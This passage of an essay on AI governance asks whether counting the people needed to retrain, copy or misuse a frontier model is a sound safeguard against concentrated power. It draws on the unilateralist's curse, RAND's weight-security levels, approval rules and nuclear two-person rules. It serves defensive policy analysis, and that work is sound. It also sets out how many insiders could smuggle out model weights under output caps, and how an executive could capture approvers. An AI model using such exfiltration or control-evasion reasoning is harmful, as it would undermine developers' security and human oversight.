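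A joint count would also do little about an autocracy that overtakes the democracies, because an autocrat is unlikely to let foreign auditors find out how many generals he needs. A threshold that slowed developers in democratic countries could even make that outcome more likely. This is a reason to prefer mild consequences, such as requiring an extra approver for retraining military models, over a halt to research. The map of research directions similarly recommends requiring several people to authorise consequential actions.

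State power weakens the case for counting only company executives. If the forecast is roughly right, a rule that halved the risk from company leaders acting alone would lower the total risk from 23 percent to about 19. The rule might also reduce the risk of a company leader partnering with a president, because the company leader would still need her own staff. But most of the remaining risk involves heads of government, whom a company-only count leaves out. Counting people still makes sense, because a president with obedient AI is dangerous for the same reason as a chief executive with it. A threshold for both would name a task, such as retraining the models that run a country's weapons, and count everyone whose agreement or help the task requires, whoever employs them.

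## Does a smaller number always mean more danger?

An auditor could correctly count every executive and official whose help a task requires and still misjudge the danger. Ten people who all answer to one founder may restrain her less than two strangers would. A model that only five people can access may also be safer than one that a hundred can access. The evidence for this objection comes mostly from a philosophy paper about well-meaning people who act alone and from work on preventing the theft of AI models. Neither discusses a person-count threshold, so applying them to one goes beyond what they cover.

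### One, 25 or 1,000

Researchers who worry about concentrated power disagree about how small a group must be for its power to be a danger. In *New 80k problem profile*, Rose Hadshar reports that some mostly fear rule by one person or a handful, while others also fear hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power.

Hadshar mentions one argument that a single ruler would be especially bad. A lone dictator might have very odd values, or never reflect on them, and most of the future's potential value would be lost. Others argue that any dictator would eventually reflect and do good. Hadshar calls the arguments on both sides "galaxy-brained" and relies more on common sense and her dislike of the idea of a universe with one dominant actor. A commenter on her post was less worried, arguing that people soon run out of selfish uses for enormous wealth, so their altruism would decide what happened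 to the rest.

A larger group is more likely to include someone who cares about outsiders. Suppose one person in ten would use great power generously, and the rulers are a random sample. The chance that a group of *n* has no such member is 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 90 percent for one ruler, 7 percent for 25 and practically zero for 1,000. But people who seize power aren't a random sample, and in a group of 25, the other 24 can outvote one generous member.

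Size also makes a plot harder to hide, though this offers protection only until the group rules openly. If each member has a 1 percent chance of exposing the plot in a given year, independently of the others, a group of 25 has a 22 percent chance of being exposed that year, and a group of 1,000 is almost certain to be.

In Venice, the nobles who ruled restrained one another well, but this did little for anyone outside their families. From 1297 the city largely restricted its Great Council to a closed set of noble families. By the early 16th century the council had more than 2,000 members. They bound the doge, their elected head of state, with so many rules that no doge managed to make himself a monarch, but ordinary Venetians still had no vote.

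The danger doesn't suddenly stop at any particular number, so any threshold is partly arbitrary. The HHI level at which US agencies presume a merger illegal is also partly arbitrary, and they have moved it before. An arbitrary line can still be useful if it fits its purpose. A threshold of three or four might be enough to stop a few people from secretly retraining a model, because the biggest change comes when a leader first needs somebody else's agreement. Preventing rule by a class of thousands requires a different tool, such as voting rights, because no plausible headcount at an AI developer would help much with that.

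### Ten directors or three outsiders

At one invented company, all ten directors must approve any retraining of the main model, but the founder can dismiss a director at any time and name a successor. At another, three people must all approve. The employees, a court and a legislative committee each choose one of them, and the chief executive can't remove any of the three. A threshold that triggered a warning below five people would flag only the second company.

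Suppose each person has an even chance of going along with an improper order. The chance that all three outsiders agree is

$$0.5^3 = 12.5\%$$

If the founder had to accept her directors' answers, the chance that all ten agreed would be about 0.1 percent. But she can replace anyone who refuses and ask the replacement. On average she would need to ask 20 people to find ten who agree, so with enough time she is almost certain to succeed.

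Her directors' refusals would still delay her and make her plans harder to keep secret, and that can matter a lot. On 20 October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned rather than do it, and his deputy also refused and left. The third in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox that evening. But the two refusals helped cause such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and Nixon resigned the following August.

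The size of the smallest sufficient group doesn't reflect the difference between the two companies, because the first company's ten compliant directors still have to vote. We could instead count everyone whom the same person can replace at will as a single person. The first company's count would then be one, and the second's would stay at three. US merger rules similarly group companies by ultimate parent.

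Without a fix like this, a company could pass the test by giving people titles without real authority. A review for the British government in 1998 found that the residents of Sark, a Channel Island with fewer than 600 people, held about 15,000 company directorships. Many were directors only on paper and followed instructions from the real owners. An AI developer that needed ten approvers could likewise promote nine junior employees and expect them to approve whatever they were sent.

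The power to dismiss someone is also only one way to influence them. An approver may depend on the chief executive for a bonus or agree with her about everything. People who object may have already resigned, leaving those who are more likely to say yes. US stock exchanges have tests for whether a director is independent of the company's management, but a controlling shareholder can often choose and remove directors who pass them.

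An auditor could learn more by asking who chose each approver, who can remove them and how quickly, and when they last refused something. Fixed terms would help protect approvers' independence, and so would pay that the chief executive doesn't set. Outside appointments have their own weakness, though. If a president gained influence over both the court and the legislative committee in the example, two of the three outsiders would no longer be independent of each other.

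### A hundred people who can each act alone

The case for fewer people is strongest when each can act without the others. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe several people who can each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All of them mean well, but each misjudges the step's value by a random amount. A harmful step becomes more likely as the number of people grows, because only one of them has to badly overestimate its value. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but hadn't.

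If *p* is the chance that one person wrongly goes ahead, the chance that at least one of *N* people does is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

In the paper's model, when the step is moderately harmful (its value is one standard deviation of the judgement errors below zero), a single person wrongly takes it about 16 percent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one takes it is about 50 percent.

Bostrom and colleagues were writing about honest mistakes, but the formula works for deliberate misuse if *p* is the chance that a person would misuse a system. Suppose it is 1 percent for everyone, and that one person's willingness has no bearing on anyone else's. If two people must agree, misuse requires at least two willing people:

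$$1-(1-p)^N-Np(1-p)^{N-1}$$

This also assumes that willing people manage to find each other.

| People with access | Chance of misuse if anyone can act alone | If any two must agree | If any three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 26.4% | 7.9% |

Going from five people to a hundred raises the risk enormously in every column. Five people who can each act alone are safer here than a hundred people, any two of whom can act together. A person-count threshold would wrongly rank the five as more dangerous, because their smallest sufficient group is one person rather than two. The size of that group does not reflect how many such groups exist, and a hundred people form 4,950 pairs.

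People can guard against honest mistakes by demanding stronger evidence before they act. Bostrom and colleagues show that sensible people become more cautious as the number of others who could act grows. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse does not apply to all agents. But none of this helps against a thief, who has no reason to become more cautious for the common good.

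### Why security experts want fewer people

Work on protecting AI models supports the same conclusion. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed security experts and set out five levels of protection for model weights. The third level, meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, lets at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through a connection that limits how much data comes out. At most 50 can work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 can make copies.

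Some of the experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to roughly the low tens. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives similar advice for the ideas behind a model, which are harder to lock away because people carry them in their heads. It recommends dividing the knowledge into compartments so that fewer people know everything. In its example of a fictional company, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data, wants to know how a secret training method depends on that data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole method into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. At the highest level of compartmentalization, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on the method, and she gets a summary that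 two of its researchers prepare and a security officer reviews.

Dividing work into compartments would make spying much harder, but it could also help a dishonest chief executive. Employees who can't talk to other teams are less likely to notice that their separate tasks add up to something improper, just as most workers on the Manhattan Project didn't know what their work was for. Compartments restrain the leadership only if they apply to the leadership too. If only the chief executive can see into all of them, she gains an advantage over the staff who might have stopped her.

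### Counting the people who must agree

Defenders of a threshold can fairly reply that the smallest sufficient group depends on whose consent a task requires, not on how many people have access. A developer can give very few people access to the weights and still require several of them to agree. The RAND reports recommend both. At RAND's third level, at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior figure such as the chief information security officer, must approve each full copy of the weights. At the fifth level, nobody can interact with the system alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also want two people to approve access to the most sensitive ideas, starting at their fourth level.

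Technical limits can raise the count as well. In one of RAND's examples, each approved researcher can take 1 gigabyte of output a month from the computers that hold the weights. A frontier model might take up 1,000 gigabytes, so the number of researchers needed to smuggle it out within a year is

$$\left\lceil \frac{1{,}000}{12 \times 1} \right\rceil = 84$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. That is more than the 50 accounts that RAND suggests as a limit. But RAND warns that a thief could probably manage with a compressed or partial copy, and suggests assuming that the useful part is at least ten times smaller. Nine researchers would then be enough.

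The reply still needs a correction because of the table's awkward result about pairs. A rule that any two of a hundred people can approve a copy is much weaker than it sounds. If one particular security officer has to approve every request from the hundred, misuse requires the officer and at least one of the others to be willing, and the risk falls to

$$0.01 \times 63.4\% \approx 0.6\%$$

An auditor should therefore report both the number of people who must agree and the number of possible combinations. The calculation also assumes that the officer is independent. For a fixed pair of strangers, the chance that both are willing is 0.01 percent. If one is the other's boss and can get agreement half the time, the chance is 0.5 percent, fifty times as high.

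More approvers aren't always better either. Bostrom and colleagues point out that giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem, because one overly pessimistic person can block something good, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can. Suppose each approver wrongly refuses 5 percent of good requests. About 10 percent of good requests then fail with two approvers, and about 40 percent with ten. That failure rate is too high when a developer has to fix a dangerous fault, so any one of several people should be able to switch a model off, even if it takes three to copy it.

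Reporting misconduct shouldn't need a colleague's permission either. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most other officials with access to them presumably wouldn't have agreed to the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes their concession that history doesn't clearly support discouraging such people. A company can require consent for retraining a model and still let any engineer call a regulator. RAND's fourth level includes instructions for contacting people outside the company about illegitimate access, such as the FBI if a senior official is involved.

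There is also a case for giving one person the final say. In the paper's model, letting only the tallest person decide removes the curse, since nobody else can act. This gives no protection if that person has bad judgement, so Bostrom and colleagues think a majority vote is usually more attractive. They add that a vote reduces the group's bias only if its members' biases are at least partly independent. For misuse, a single decision-maker gives a 1 percent risk in the example above, which is far lower than the risk with a hundred people who can each act alone and far higher than the risk with two independent people who must agree.

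### Two keys and one president

The United States has used both arrangements for its nuclear weapons for decades. Under its two-person rule, two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is with a weapon, and each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the underground centres that control Minuteman missiles, two officers have to turn their switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second pair in another centre normally has to send the launch command too, so an unauthorised launch would take at least four officers.

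The rule guards against a rogue officer, but much less against the president, whose order needs no one else's approval. The officers who receive the order check that it is genuine but aren't supposed to judge whether it is wise. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

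Officers must refuse an illegal order, but nobody knows how well that safeguard would work. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded US nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that if he had doubted an order's legality, he would have said he wasn't ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would happen next, Kehler said he didn't know.

The same weapon therefore has very different counts depending on who wants to launch it. Four officers who want to launch on their own need each other's agreement, and the system is designed to make that unlikely. When the president gives the order, the same four still have to turn their switches, but the Air Force has selected and trained them to do so. A count of everyone whose help the president needs would include them and make him look much more constrained than he is.

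AI developers could easily repeat this mistake if they copy the two-person rule. If two engineers must approve each copy of the weights, neither can steal them alone. But if the chief executive can order both to approve and fire them if they refuse, the rule barely restrains her. An auditor would have to ask whether each approver may refuse a request because it is wrong, or only because of errors in the paperwork.

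Sole authority over nuclear weapons began partly as a restraint. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Harry Truman ordered the military not to drop any more atomic bombs without his express permission. Until then it had authority to use further bombs as they became ready. Moving the decision from several commanders to one president probably made another bombing less likely that week, as the tallest-decides rule predicts.

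Later, speed became the main argument for leaving the decision with one person. A missile from Russia could reach the United States in about half an hour, which might leave the president only minutes to decide. Retraining a large model takes far longer, and copying its weights to a new data centre can usually wait until the next day. At RAND's fourth level, even a change to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours so that several people can see it and object. A chief executive could also wait a day for someone she can't dismiss to agree.
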